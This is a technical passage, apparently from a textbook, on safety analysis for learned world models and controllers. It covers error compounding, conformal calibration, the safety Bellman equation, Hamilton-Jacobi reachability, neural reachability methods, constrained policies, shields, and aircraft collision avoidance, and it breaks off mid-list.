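A model can also get the probabilities of outcomes wrong. If one stop in 20 happens on ice, a video model that always shows a dry stop produces plausible videos but the wrong distribution of outcomes. *PAWBench* checks whether video generators recover the correct distribution when run repeatedly from the same start. Odyssey's *Introducing CaliBench* describes a similar test, in which no model was best on every scene. Lowering a setting called guidance made the generated outcomes less concentrated, but also made the videos harder to score.

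### How errors grow over a plan

A planner feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, so errors build up. Let f be the real dynamics and f̂ the model, and let Eₖ be the distance between the predicted state ŝₖ and the real state sₖ after k steps. Suppose that the model is wrong by at most e in a single step from any real state on the way. Suppose also that if two states differ by some amount, the model's predictions from them differ by at most L times that amount. Then, for the same action a,

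Eₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖f̂(ŝₖ, a) − f̂(sₖ, a)‖ + ‖f̂(sₖ, a) − f(sₖ, a)‖ ≤ L·Eₖ + e

The first term is the old error carried forward and the second is the new error. Starting from E₀ = 0, the bound is e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. After k steps, the sum is

Eₖ ≤ e(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply ke if L = 1. With e = 1 cm and L = 1.1, the bound after 20 steps is about 57 cm. For the vehicle, 20 steps of 0.1 s cover the whole 2 s stop, so more than half of the 1 m tolerance on either side of the 2 m mark is gone. After 40 steps, the bound is 4.4 m. If L were 0.9, old errors would fade and the bound would never exceed 10 cm.

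The bound can be very loose, since it assumes that every error adds to the last and that the model amplifies them as much as possible at each step. In the vehicle's own equations, a speed error of 0.1 m/s puts the predicted position off by 20 cm after 20 steps and 1 m after 100, so the position error grows linearly, not exponentially. If errors in metres and in metres per second are weighted equally, L for these equations is about 1.05. Over 100 steps, the bound therefore allows an initial error to grow 148-fold, although it can actually grow at most about tenfold.

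Finding e is also hard, because the bound requires the largest one-step error anywhere along the route, and a test set shows only the errors that occurred in it.

### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* replaces the largest possible error with one that later cases will exceed only with a chosen probability. For a 5% level, the designer proceeds as follows:

1. Finish training the model and make no further changes to it.
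2. Make n new test stops, and record how much longer each one was than the model predicted.
3. Sort these overruns from smallest to largest.
4. Take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
5. Add it to every later prediction of the stopping distance.

With 19 stops, the position is 0.95 × 20 = 19, which is the largest overrun. Suppose it is 0.8 m. The vehicle's next stop exceeds the prediction padded by 0.8 m only if its overrun is the largest of all 20. If each stop is equally likely to be the worst, the probability of that is 1/20, or 5%. With only 18 stops, the probability would be 1/19, about 5.3%, so no recorded overrun is large enough to serve as the threshold for a 5% level. In general, a level δ needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration points, which is 99 for a 1% level.

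The calculation doesn't require an accurate model, but a less accurate model gets a larger margin. If the designer needs a bound for a whole run, they can record the largest error at any step of the run.

It does require *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 20 overruns is equally likely. This holds when all the stops are independent draws from the same conditions. It fails if the brakes wear out between the tests and the next stop, or if the 19 points are neighbouring frames of one drive and so nearly repeat each other. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calibrated a filter on unsafe actions and took only one from each of 598 recorded runs.

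The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn and over future stops. With 19 calibration stops, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all of them fall among the mildest 90% of all stops, in which case the true failure rate is above 10%. If one stop in 20 is on a wet road, the bound could fail on every wet stop and still meet the 5% level.

A planner can break exchangeability by choosing actions unlike those in the test data. Suppose the 19 test stops came from a human driver who brakes early and gently, and the planner brakes late and hard. The tyres are then much closer to sliding than in any of the tests, so the model's errors may be larger, even though neither the vehicle nor the model has changed.

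Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect with a DINO-WM model and 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm. They calibrated error sets to contain the true result 90% of the time, using a sample weighted towards small arm movements, and then tested them on samples weighted towards large ones. As the test samples differed more from the calibration sample, coverage fell to 82%, then 69%, then 55%.

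Their remedy is to weight each calibration point by how many times more often it occurs under the new policy than under the old one. A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart can estimate this ratio without outcome data. With estimated weights, coverage in the hardest case returned to 91%. The weighting reduced precision, because the 500 calibration points then carried only as much information as about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 to limit this loss reduced coverage to 84%.

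This case was favourable because the shift depended on a single known quantity and no live planner was involved. Weighting also cannot help with states that never occurred during calibration. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) handles such states by calibrating a second region, which contains most of the latent states in the calibration data, and requiring the planner to stay inside it.

### Checking predictions against real robots

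The most direct test of a model is to give it the actions a robot took and compare its prediction with what happened. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven video models on four tasks: picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each model predicted the rest of an episode from the first camera image and the recorded actions. The episodes that people performed, by hand or by remotely controlling a robot, lasted about two minutes, and about 40% of the attempts in them failed.

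The table gives results for the five models run on the AgiBot G2 robot, on scales from 0 to 100. The outcome score measures whether the prediction reached the same physical result, such as a fruit in the gripper. The combined score averages the outcome score with scores for the position and appearance of the arm and objects.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full episode | Combined, first 30 s | Combined, full episode |
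|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Every model's combined score fell over the full episode, including the scores of the two models tested only on human hands. Relying on a short test can also lead to choosing the wrong model. Cosmos 3 had the second-best combined score over 30 seconds but the worst over full episodes, while IRASim rose from last to second. GE-Sim 2.0 led throughout, but its developers had pretrained it on this robot's predecessor, and its lead was much smaller on a different robot.

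All seven models predicted the arm or hand better than the object it was handling. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. In one example, the real gripper closed beside a piece of fruit, but the model showed a successful grasp. A planner using that prediction would continue as if the gripper were holding the fruit. Such errors matter even more when an optimiser chooses the actions, because it tends to select actions that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

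### Errors that an average hides

Suppose a model predicts the vehicle's stopping distance for 1,000 stops from 10 m/s. On 990 dry stops it is wrong by 5 cm, and on 10 icy ones it predicts 10 m when the vehicle needs 25 m. The average error is 20 cm, well within the 1 m tolerance, but the vehicle hits the wall on every icy stop.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found a similar problem with a robot that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. A simple classifier, given the latent encoding of an ordinary camera image, was 87% accurate at telling whether the wax was too hot. But most images showed safe wax, and accuracy was only 63% when the safe and overheated classes counted equally. A safety filter built on this model failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials. With a thermal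 camera added, it succeeded in all 20 trials.

In their second task, the camera images showed spills but not whether an opaque bottle held any rice. The camera-only model predicted that a spill was unlikely for more than half of the action sequences that then caused one. Adding a touch sensor reduced these mistakes to one.

A model can also lose information that the camera captures. Mootz and colleagues placed a block in a maze through which a planner steered a ball. The block was visible, but the world model's latent state barely changed with the block's position. They used conformal calibration to set a filter on this latent state to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions. The filter accepted 1.8% of them overall, but 15.3% of those where the block was the danger. The overall rate stayed below 2% because most of the unsafe actions involved the walls.

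Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that a model can achieve a perfect training score while discarding information the controller needs. They consider linear systems with a stable part, where disturbances die out, and an unstable part, where they grow unless a controller corrects them. If the stable part evolves independently of the unstable one, an encoder that keeps only the stable part can predict its own next latent state exactly, and its encodings can be as spread out as the training requires. This minimises both terms of the loss but gives the controller no information about the part that needs correcting. When they trained such a model on a linearised cart balancing a pole, the controller failed to stabilise the system. They propose also training the model to infer which actions led from one latent state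 to a later one. If it can do this exactly, the encoder cannot have discarded anything that the actions can influence within that time.

Rare events are a problem even for capable agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that the policy of any agent that does well enough on a wide range of goals contains a model of its environment. For an event of probability P, the error in that model is at most

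√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of successive subgoals the agent can handle and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With n = 101 and δ = 10%, an event of probability 50% has an error of at most 7.5 percentage points. For an event of probability 1%, the limit is 1.5 points, so the agent could treat it as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

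Averaging error over an image causes the same problem on a smaller scale. *MEND* (2026) finds that errors in latent predictions become more concentrated in particular regions as they grow, so a large error around one object may barely change the score for the whole scene.

For the vehicle, the designer should therefore test the model's predictions of stopping distance separately on dry, wet and icy roads, with many tests close to the boundary of the recoverable states. The designer should also count overestimates and underestimates separately, because a vehicle that stops 1 m later than predicted uses up half the distance to the wall, whereas one that stops 1 m earlier just leaves some road unused.

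## Finding the states from which failure can still be avoided

The vehicle's state is recoverable exactly when d is at least v²/10. Few systems have such a formula, so for the others an algorithm has to find the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states by working backwards from the failure set through the model.

### Recoverable and control-invariant sets

Let l(s) be the *signed margin* of state s, a number that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. For the vehicle, it can be the distance to the wall. A state is recoverable if some policy keeps l at zero or above at every later step. A set is control-invariant if every state in it has an action that leads to a state in the set.

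The recoverable states form a control-invariant set, because a policy that avoids failure from one state also avoids it from the next state on its path. They are also the largest such set outside the failure set, because every state in a control-invariant set without failures is recoverable, since the system can stay in that set forever. Smaller control-invariant sets are often easier to find. For the vehicle, one such set contains every state in which it is standing still short of the wall.

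### The safety Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the smallest margin that occurs in a run from s when the agent acts to make that smallest margin as large as possible. The state is recoverable exactly when V(s) is at least 0. The smallest margin of a run is either the present one or the smallest one from the next step on, which gives the *safety Bellman equation*:

V(s) = min{l(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

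The ordinary Bellman equation of reinforcement learning adds the present reward to the value of the next state. Adding doesn't work for safety, because large safety margins at some steps can offset a crash at another. A run with margins of 6, 3, −1 and 5 has a higher total than a run with margins of 3, 1, 0 and 0 (13 against 4), but only the first run enters the failure set, at the step where its margin is −1. Comparing the smallest margins, −1 and 0, correctly ranks the second run as safer.

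Suppose the vehicle drives along a row of cells toward a wall d cells away. At each step, it changes its speed by at most one unit and then moves as many cells as its new speed. The margin l = d − 1 is the number of free cells between the vehicle and the wall. From speed 3, the hardest braking moves the vehicle 2 cells, then 1, then 0, so the state is recoverable only if the margin is at least 3, which means d ≥ 4.

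An algorithm can find this without knowing that braking is the right response. It sets V = l everywhere and then applies the equation to all states again and again. For speed 3, V changes as follows:

| Distance to the wall | Start | After 1 sweep | After 2 sweeps | After 3 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 cells | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 cells | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each sweep extends the horizon by one step. The state at three cells still looks safe after one sweep because the crash comes on the second step. An algorithm that stops too early can accept unrecoverable states as safe.

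Working outwards from a known control-invariant set avoids this problem. The algorithm can start with the states where the vehicle is standing still, then add the states from which it can stop without failing: speed 1 from one cell away, speed 2 from two, and speed 3 from four. The set is control-invariant at every stage, so stopping the algorithm early only leaves out some recoverable states. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* that these enlarged sets are useful as end conditions for short plans.

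For the original vehicle, V = d − v²/10 is the distance in metres that would remain after stopping under full braking. The slope of V also shows which action is best. When the vehicle brakes at b m/s², V changes at a rate of −v + bv/5 metres per second. Full braking at 5 m/s² keeps V constant, while braking at only 3 m/s² when the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s reduces V by 4 metres per second.

### A game against the worst case

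Now suppose the road is wet and can carry the vehicle one extra cell in any step in which it moves. The designer can treat the road as an opponent that always makes the worst choice:

V(s) = min{l(s), max over actions of (min over disturbances of V(next state))}

From speed 3, the vehicle moves for two steps before it stops and may cover five cells, so the wall must be at least six cells away.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the same game in continuous time. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write its equation as

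max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − l} = 0

H = max over actions of (min over disturbances of ∇V · f)

where τ is the time remaining, f is the rate at which the state changes, and V = l when no time remains. The second term keeps V from exceeding the present margin. Where V is below that margin, the first term makes V change with τ at the rate that results when both players act as well as they can. In the version of Mballo and colleagues, the opponent may react to the agent's present action but has no knowledge of its future ones.

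The exact solution guarantees safety against every disturbance within the stated bounds, even unlikely ones. If each slide on the wet road has an independent 10% chance of happening, the vehicle at speed 3 has an 81% chance of stopping in time from four cells away, 99% from five and 100% from six. The game still classes both four and five cells as unrecoverable.

Fontanari and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the largest possible disturbance is four times as strong as the control. In a worst-case analysis, the system can never reach its target from outside. But disturbances near that limit are very rare, and the system reaches the target with high probability from many states.

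### Random outcomes and targets

When outcomes are random, we can average over disturbances instead of taking the worst one. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that records only whether a state is a failure, because averaging margins would again let good outcomes offset crashes. The value is then the probability of staying safe. It is 0 in the failure set, and elsewhere it is the average value of the next states under the best action.

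The probability of avoiding failure forever doesn't distinguish safer states from riskier ones if the system is never free of risk. Even a constant 0.1% risk at each step makes eventual failure certain, so every state gets a value of 0.

With a target set, a run can end in success. For a fixed policy, the reach-avoid probability is the chance of reaching the target without failing first. It is 1 in the target set, 0 in the failure set, and everywhere else the average of its values at the possible next states, weighted by their likelihood. Fontanari and colleagues trained a network on this rule for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop past a line without falling. When they removed the target, the network classified every state as unsafe, because the only fixed values left were the 0s for falls and nothing kept the other estimates from drifting towards 0.

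Without randomness, the designer can add a second margin m(s), which is zero or positive inside the target set:

V(s) = min{l(s), max{m(s), max over actions of V(next state)}}

V is at least 0 exactly when the agent can reach the target without failing first. If the target is a stop exactly two cells from the wall, the vehicle at speed 3 must start at least five cells away. From four cells away, it can stop safely, but it ends up one cell past the target and cannot reverse.

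### How the cost grows

A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million cells in three dimensions and 10¹² in six. At four bytes per value, the smaller grid takes 4 MB of memory and the larger one 4 TB. A computer that updates 100 million cells per second finishes one sweep of the smaller grid in a hundredth of a second, but needs almost three hours for the larger one. Each additional state variable multiplies the work by 100. The time budget that Mballo and colleagues propose for soft constraints is one such variable.

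According to Ganai and colleagues, grids are practical only up to about six dimensions. Each solution also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. According to Jang and Xiao's *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), solving a three-dimensional problem again takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. That delay may be acceptable when a warehouse robot meets a new floor plan, but solving a six-dimensional problem again takes too long.

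Choosing different variables sometimes reduces the number needed. In one test problem that Givens and colleagues use, an aircraft must avoid another that is chasing it. Describing both aircraft separately takes six numbers, but only their relative position and heading matter for a collision, so three are enough.

*Decomposition* splits a system into parts that do not affect one another. If a drone moves independently along three axes, with a position and a speed for each, three grids of 10,000 cells can replace one of 10¹². However, this method may classify safe states as unsafe. For example, the drone may be bound to cross the range of positions that an obstacle occupies on each axis, but never touch the obstacle because it crosses these ranges at different times. The separate grids cannot show this.

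Obstacles that are far enough away can also be ignored. Jang and Xiao cap the margin at δ, which leaves the set of recoverable states unchanged. They prove that an obstacle then has no effect on V if its distance from the robot is greater than δ plus the farthest the robot can travel within the horizon. For a robot with a top speed of 10 m/s, a horizon of 2 s and δ = 1 m, this rules out obstacles more than 21 m away.

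### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, uses a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. This requires formulas for the dynamics but no solved examples. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues trained such a network for a rocket landing with six state variables in about two hours on one graphics card (*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, 2023).

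A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. The planner may reject recoverable states where the network's V is too low, which lowers performance, and accept unrecoverable ones where V is too high. Jang and Xiao prove that even a function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere can be wrong, but only by being too high. Real networks also have fitting errors in both directions. Givens and colleagues found that DeepReach's value was too high in about 34% of states in the three-variable aircraft problem and 53% in the six-variable one.

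Their own method, ConDR, biases its estimate of the value V downward. It computes V as the present margin l minus τ times a positive network output, so V can never exceed l. Training aims for ∂V/∂τ − H to be at most −ε instead of 0, and an extra penalty stops the network from classing everything as unsafe. They prove that the exact solution of this altered problem is at most ετ below the true value and never above it. With ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, that solution is at most 0.02 too low, in a problem where coming within 0.25 counts as a collision. The proof does not cover the trained network, which only approximates the exact solution.

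In the six-variable problem, DeepReach classed 1.23% of the unsafe states as safe, and ConDR 0.06%. In return, ConDR classed 0.65% of the safe states as unsafe, up from 0.32%. Givens and colleagues also let each network override a simple controller whenever V fell to zero, and counted collisions:

| Problem | State variables | No override | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
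| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three cars | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor near a cylinder | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Some of these runs may have started in unrecoverable states. But even when every run of the six-variable problem started in a state that the exact solution showed to be safe, ConDR collided in 7.8% of runs against a pursuer trained to be as dangerous as possible. This is far more than one might expect from its 0.06% error rate. One likely reason is that the evasive action depends on the slope of V, which can be wrong even where the sign of V is right.

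DeepReach must be retrained for each arrangement of obstacles, which takes minutes to hours. Jang and Xiao trained one network on many small scenes, using only the obstacles close enough to matter, and the network takes milliseconds to prepare for a new scene. In tests with a simulated car, it was the only method that almost never collided while recognising about as many safe states as DeepReach retrained for each scene.

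### Learning the value from experience

DeepReach cannot handle a simulator that provides no formulas, or a legged robot whose motion changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground. Reinforcement learning needs only samples of what happened, but the safety Bellman equation has more than one solution. For example, if no margin is below −50, setting V to −50 in every state satisfies the equation. The grid algorithm finds the right solution because it starts from V = l, whereas a network starts from arbitrary values.

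Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)l(s) + γ min{l(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

Each update now brings any two estimates closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. But the update gives the present margin too much weight. In the grid example, a vehicle at speed 5 needs the wall to be at least 11 cells away. At 10 cells, the true value is −1, but with γ = 0.9 the equation gives +0.86, so the state looks recoverable. With γ = 0.99 it gives −0.80, which has the right sign. Practitioners therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training.

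Newer versions are designed to keep the boundary exact at any discount. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives an equation whose solution is zero at exactly the same states as the undiscounted value. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward only for safe arrival, and a larger one for arriving sooner. Discounting shrinks the reward for a late arrival but never to zero, so the set of states with some chance of success stays the same.

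The size of the discounted value is still misleading. Pan and colleagues prove that it can give a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, but the bound shrinks with every step the task takes. With a discount of 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 300 steps gets a bound of at most about 5%. They add a correction for this shrinkage. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) instead rewrites the probability exactly as an ordinary sum of rewards.

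Learning from one step at a time is also slow, because each update passes information about a failure back by only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, about 100 on average, before relying on the network's estimate. Tests on a simulated humanoid robot measured how often each method classed a state as safe when the robot was going to fail. On flat ground, the rate was 49% for one-step learning and 0.2% for λ-Reachability. With obstacles to avoid, the rates were 60% and 6%, respectively.

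The advantage was smaller on the real robot. The shares were 72% and 31% when people threw balls at it, and 45% and 20% when they pushed it. In the pushing test, a version that looked only two steps ahead on average did slightly better, perhaps because noisy sensors made the distant future hard to predict. These networks evaluate one fixed policy, so even when the robot would fall under that policy, another might still have recovered.

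Whether a policy stays safe also depends on the states it is trained on. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that a policy trained for good average results can neglect rare states that are difficult but recoverable, such as driving fast on ice. Training only on the worst case doesn't help if no policy can avoid failure there, because every policy then scores the same. Unrecoverable states are also hard to identify. In a system without randomness, one success proves that a state is recoverable, but a failure may just mean that the policy is bad. Yu and colleagues' method estimates which starting states are recoverable, concentrates on those it has not yet solved, and keeps practising the ones it has. In simulated robot tasks, its policies stayed safe from over 50% more of the difficult starting states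 than those of the best earlier method.

Fontanari and colleagues compared their reach-avoid probabilities with a learned worst-case method on Hopper and a drone race, each with 12 state variables. They ran 4,000 trials from each of 1,000 test states to find which had at least a 99% chance of success. Under random disturbances, the probabilities identified these states more accurately than the worst-case method, but they took much longer to compute (eight and a half hours for Hopper, against six minutes). When Hopper switched to a backup policy whenever its predicted chance of success fell below 99%, it succeeded in only 97.2% of runs. Fontanari and colleagues suspect that the original policy led the robot into states unlike those in the training data.

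### Getting a guarantee back

Unlike an exact solution, a network that is accurate on test states may be wrong on the states between them. Givens and colleagues prove that raising the safety threshold from 0 to δ times the horizon excludes every unrecoverable state, where δ is the largest amount by which ∂V/∂τ − H exceeds zero anywhere. However, sampling can only estimate δ. From 200,000 samples, they obtained a bound that holds on 99% of the states and times they sampled from, with 99.9% confidence. In the three-car problem, the raised threshold excluded 38% of all states for DeepReach and 25% for ConDR.

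Conformal calibration can set the threshold from complete runs instead. In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) simulated three million starts of a similar three-car problem and compared the closest approach in each run with the network's prediction. Before calibration, the network wrongly classed 0.8% to 2.2% of test starts as safe, depending on how aggressively the cars drove. Afterwards it wrongly classed none as safe, but it rejected safe starts that made up 7% to 16% of the test set. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) run a similar statistical test while the robot is operating, so that it can certify a new safe set when the obstacles change.

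Formal verification can cover every state. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use a solver to check that no state in the network's safe set is a failure and that a fixed backup policy leads from every state in the set to another state in it. If both conditions hold, the backup policy can keep the system safe forever. Because the check can take very long, they first search for violations with a faster method, retrain the network on what they find, and run the solver only when the search finds nothing more. A small race car using the resulting network had no safety violations on a real track that was new to it.

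The solver examines a network's approximation of how the car moves, and the proof assumes this approximation is exact. The verified set contains only states from which that particular backup policy recovers.

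## Computing a complete policy in advance

Usually several actions keep the vehicle in a recoverable state, and it still has to choose the one that will get it to the target soonest. If the model has a limited number of states and gives the probability of every transition, an algorithm can find the best action for each state before the vehicle sets off.

### Value iteration

Suppose the vehicle is crossing an icy yard towards the wall. A very coarse model has two states, Far and Near, and the vehicle can drive fast or slowly in each. A run ends when the vehicle parks in the target set or slides into the wall.

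| State | Action | Moves on | Stays in the same state | Hits the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | fast | 98% (to Near) | 0% | 2% |
| Far | slow | 50% (to Near) | 50% | 0% |
| Near | fast | 90% (parks) | 0% | 10% |
| Near | slow | 50% (parks) | 50% | 0% |

Each step costs 1, and hitting the wall costs another 20. Let V(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s, with V = 0 once the run has ended. It satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation:

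V(s) = min over actions of (expected cost of this step + average of V over the next states)

*Value iteration* starts with V = 0 everywhere and applies this equation to all states again and again:

| Sweep | V(Near) | Cost of fast in Far | Cost of slow in Far | V(Far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.38 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.87 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.12 |
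| Limit | 2 | 3.36 | 3.68 | 3.36 |

In Near, driving slowly is best throughout, because driving fast costs 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. In Far, driving slowly looks better for the first three sweeps. After three sweeps, V counts only the next three steps, so it leaves out much of the time that slow driving takes. Driving fast is better from the fourth sweep on, so an algorithm that stopped earlier would store the wrong action.

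With a discount factor γ, each sweep multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. For γ = 0.99, cutting that error to a hundredth of its initial size takes at most about 460 sweeps.

### The visitation linear programme

Value iteration needs a price for each crash. If the designer has a limit instead, say crashes on at most 1% of runs, a *linear programme* can use it directly. This is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the variables. Here, the variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times per run that the vehicle takes action a in state s. The problem is to minimise the total number of steps, which is the sum of all four variables, subject to

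x(Far, fast) + x(Far, slow) = 1 + 0.5x(Far, slow)

x(Near, fast) + x(Near, slow) = 0.98x(Far, fast) + 0.5x(Far, slow) + 0.5x(Near, slow)

0.02x(Far, fast) + 0.1x(Near, fast) ≤ 0.01

and no variable may be negative. The first two lines are *flow balance*: the number of times the vehicle acts in a state equals the number of times it starts or arrives there. The third line is the crash budget.

The solution is x(Far, fast) = 0.5, x(Far, slow) = 1, x(Near, fast) = 0 and x(Near, slow) = 1.98, for a total of 3.48 steps. To get the policy, the designer divides each variable by the total for its state. In Near, the vehicle always drives slowly. In Far, it drives fast with probability 0.5/1.5, or one third, each time it chooses. Since a slow step often leaves it in Far, where it chooses again, it ends up driving fast in half of all runs, which halves the 2% risk to the permitted 1%.

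Always driving slowly would take 4 steps with no crashes. Always driving fast in Far would take 2.96 steps on average, with a 2% crash rate. Crashes account for 0.04 of the 1.04 steps saved because they end runs early, so this objective slightly rewards crashing, and the budget is needed to limit this effect.

Solving the programme also gives the Lagrange multiplier of the budget, which is 52 steps per crash.

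### Policies that randomise or remember

If a linear programme has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be non-negative. This problem has two flow constraints and one budget, so it has a solution with at most three non-zero variables. Each state the vehicle visits needs at least one non-zero variable, so the vehicle has to randomise in at most one state. Each further budget can add one more random choice.

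Reading off the policy in this way works when every run is bound to end, or when the formula discounts the future. It can fail when the agent can wait forever. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states: a start, a target and a failure. At each step the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or try to reach the target. An attempt leaves it at the start 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, it ends in failure with probability β and at the target with probability 1 − β.

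Suppose β is 20% and the designer allows failure in at most 16% of runs. A *stationary* policy uses the same action probabilities whenever it is in a given state. If it tries with any probability above zero, it keeps trying until the run is over and fails in 20% of runs, so the only stationary policy within the limit never tries and never reaches the target. But an agent that tosses a weighted coin once, and then either keeps trying (80%) or waits forever (20%), fails in 16% of runs and succeeds in 64%.

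The linear programme for this problem uses long-run shares of time, and it finds the right optimum: 64% at the target, 16% in failure and 20% waiting at the start. But the usual division wrongly gives the policy "always wait", because in the long run the agent does nothing else at the start. Omidi and colleagues use a second set of variables from the same programme, which describes how the agent moves before it settles down, to get a second policy. The agent follows this policy at first, then switches permanently to the long-run one at a random moment. In the example, it gives up for good with probability 1/41 before each try. The agent has to remember only whether it has switched. Alternatively, it could use a clock and try less and less often as time passes.

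The success rate of the best stationary policy can provably fall short by almost 100 percentage points. When β is 1% and the failure limit is 0.99%, stationary policies never succeed, but the coin toss succeeds 98% of the time. A designer might then reasonably consider raising the limit to 1%.

The differences were smaller in a simulated task where a ship had to reach a port in gusty wind without hitting an island or the riverbanks. It could also anchor in shallow water and stay there. Omidi and colleagues compared their switching policy with the stationary one taken from the same solution at 12 safety levels. The two tied at three levels, and at the others the switching policy reached the port up to 16% more often (16.0% of runs against 13.8%). The safety level had a much larger effect. When the ship had to stay safe in 85% of runs, it reached the port in 40%. At 95%, it reached the port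 in only 8% and spent the rest of its safe runs at anchor.

### Shields

A *shield* removes dangerous actions and leaves the choice among the others to a separate task policy, which may be a neural network still in training. The designer first computes the risk of each action by *probabilistic model checking*. For every state and action, a program finds the lowest probability of failure that is still achievable after that action:

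p(s, a) = average over next states s′ of (min over actions a′ of p(s′, a′))

where the minimum counts as 1 in the failure set and 0 in the target set. In the icy yard, p is 2% for driving fast in Far, 10% for driving fast in Near and 0 for driving slowly. A threshold of 5% therefore removes only driving fast in Near. A task policy that wants to arrive quickly then drives fast in Far and slowly in Near, and crashes in 2% of runs.

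The threshold applies to single actions, so it doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. If driving fast in Near had a risk of 4%, a 5% threshold would allow it in both states, and a vehicle that always drove fast would crash in 5.9% of runs. The calculation for Far assumes that the vehicle will drive as safely as possible later, but the task policy may not do so. A fixed threshold can also remove every action in a state that is already dangerous. The designer can avoid this by keeping any action whose risk is close to that of the safest action.

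Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shield, built from a temporal-logic requirement and an abstract model of the environment, blocked any action that could lead to a violation of the requirement. Nils Jansen and colleagues added probabilities to shields in 2020. Agents with their shield needed far fewer episodes to learn in Pac-Man and a service-robot task. The 2026 work on recovery-based shielding extends shields to Gaussian process models.

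### ACAS X

In aviation, a precomputed policy has become an international standard. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It projects both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds and applies many hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and 62-fold if both have it and their pilots comply.

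Pilots don't always follow TCAS advisories. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS advised one crew to climb, but the pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend and collided with an aircraft that was descending on the advice of its own TCAS. The system also gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing a rule will affect its behavior.

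Its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, set out the original design. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, describes an encounter by five variables:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
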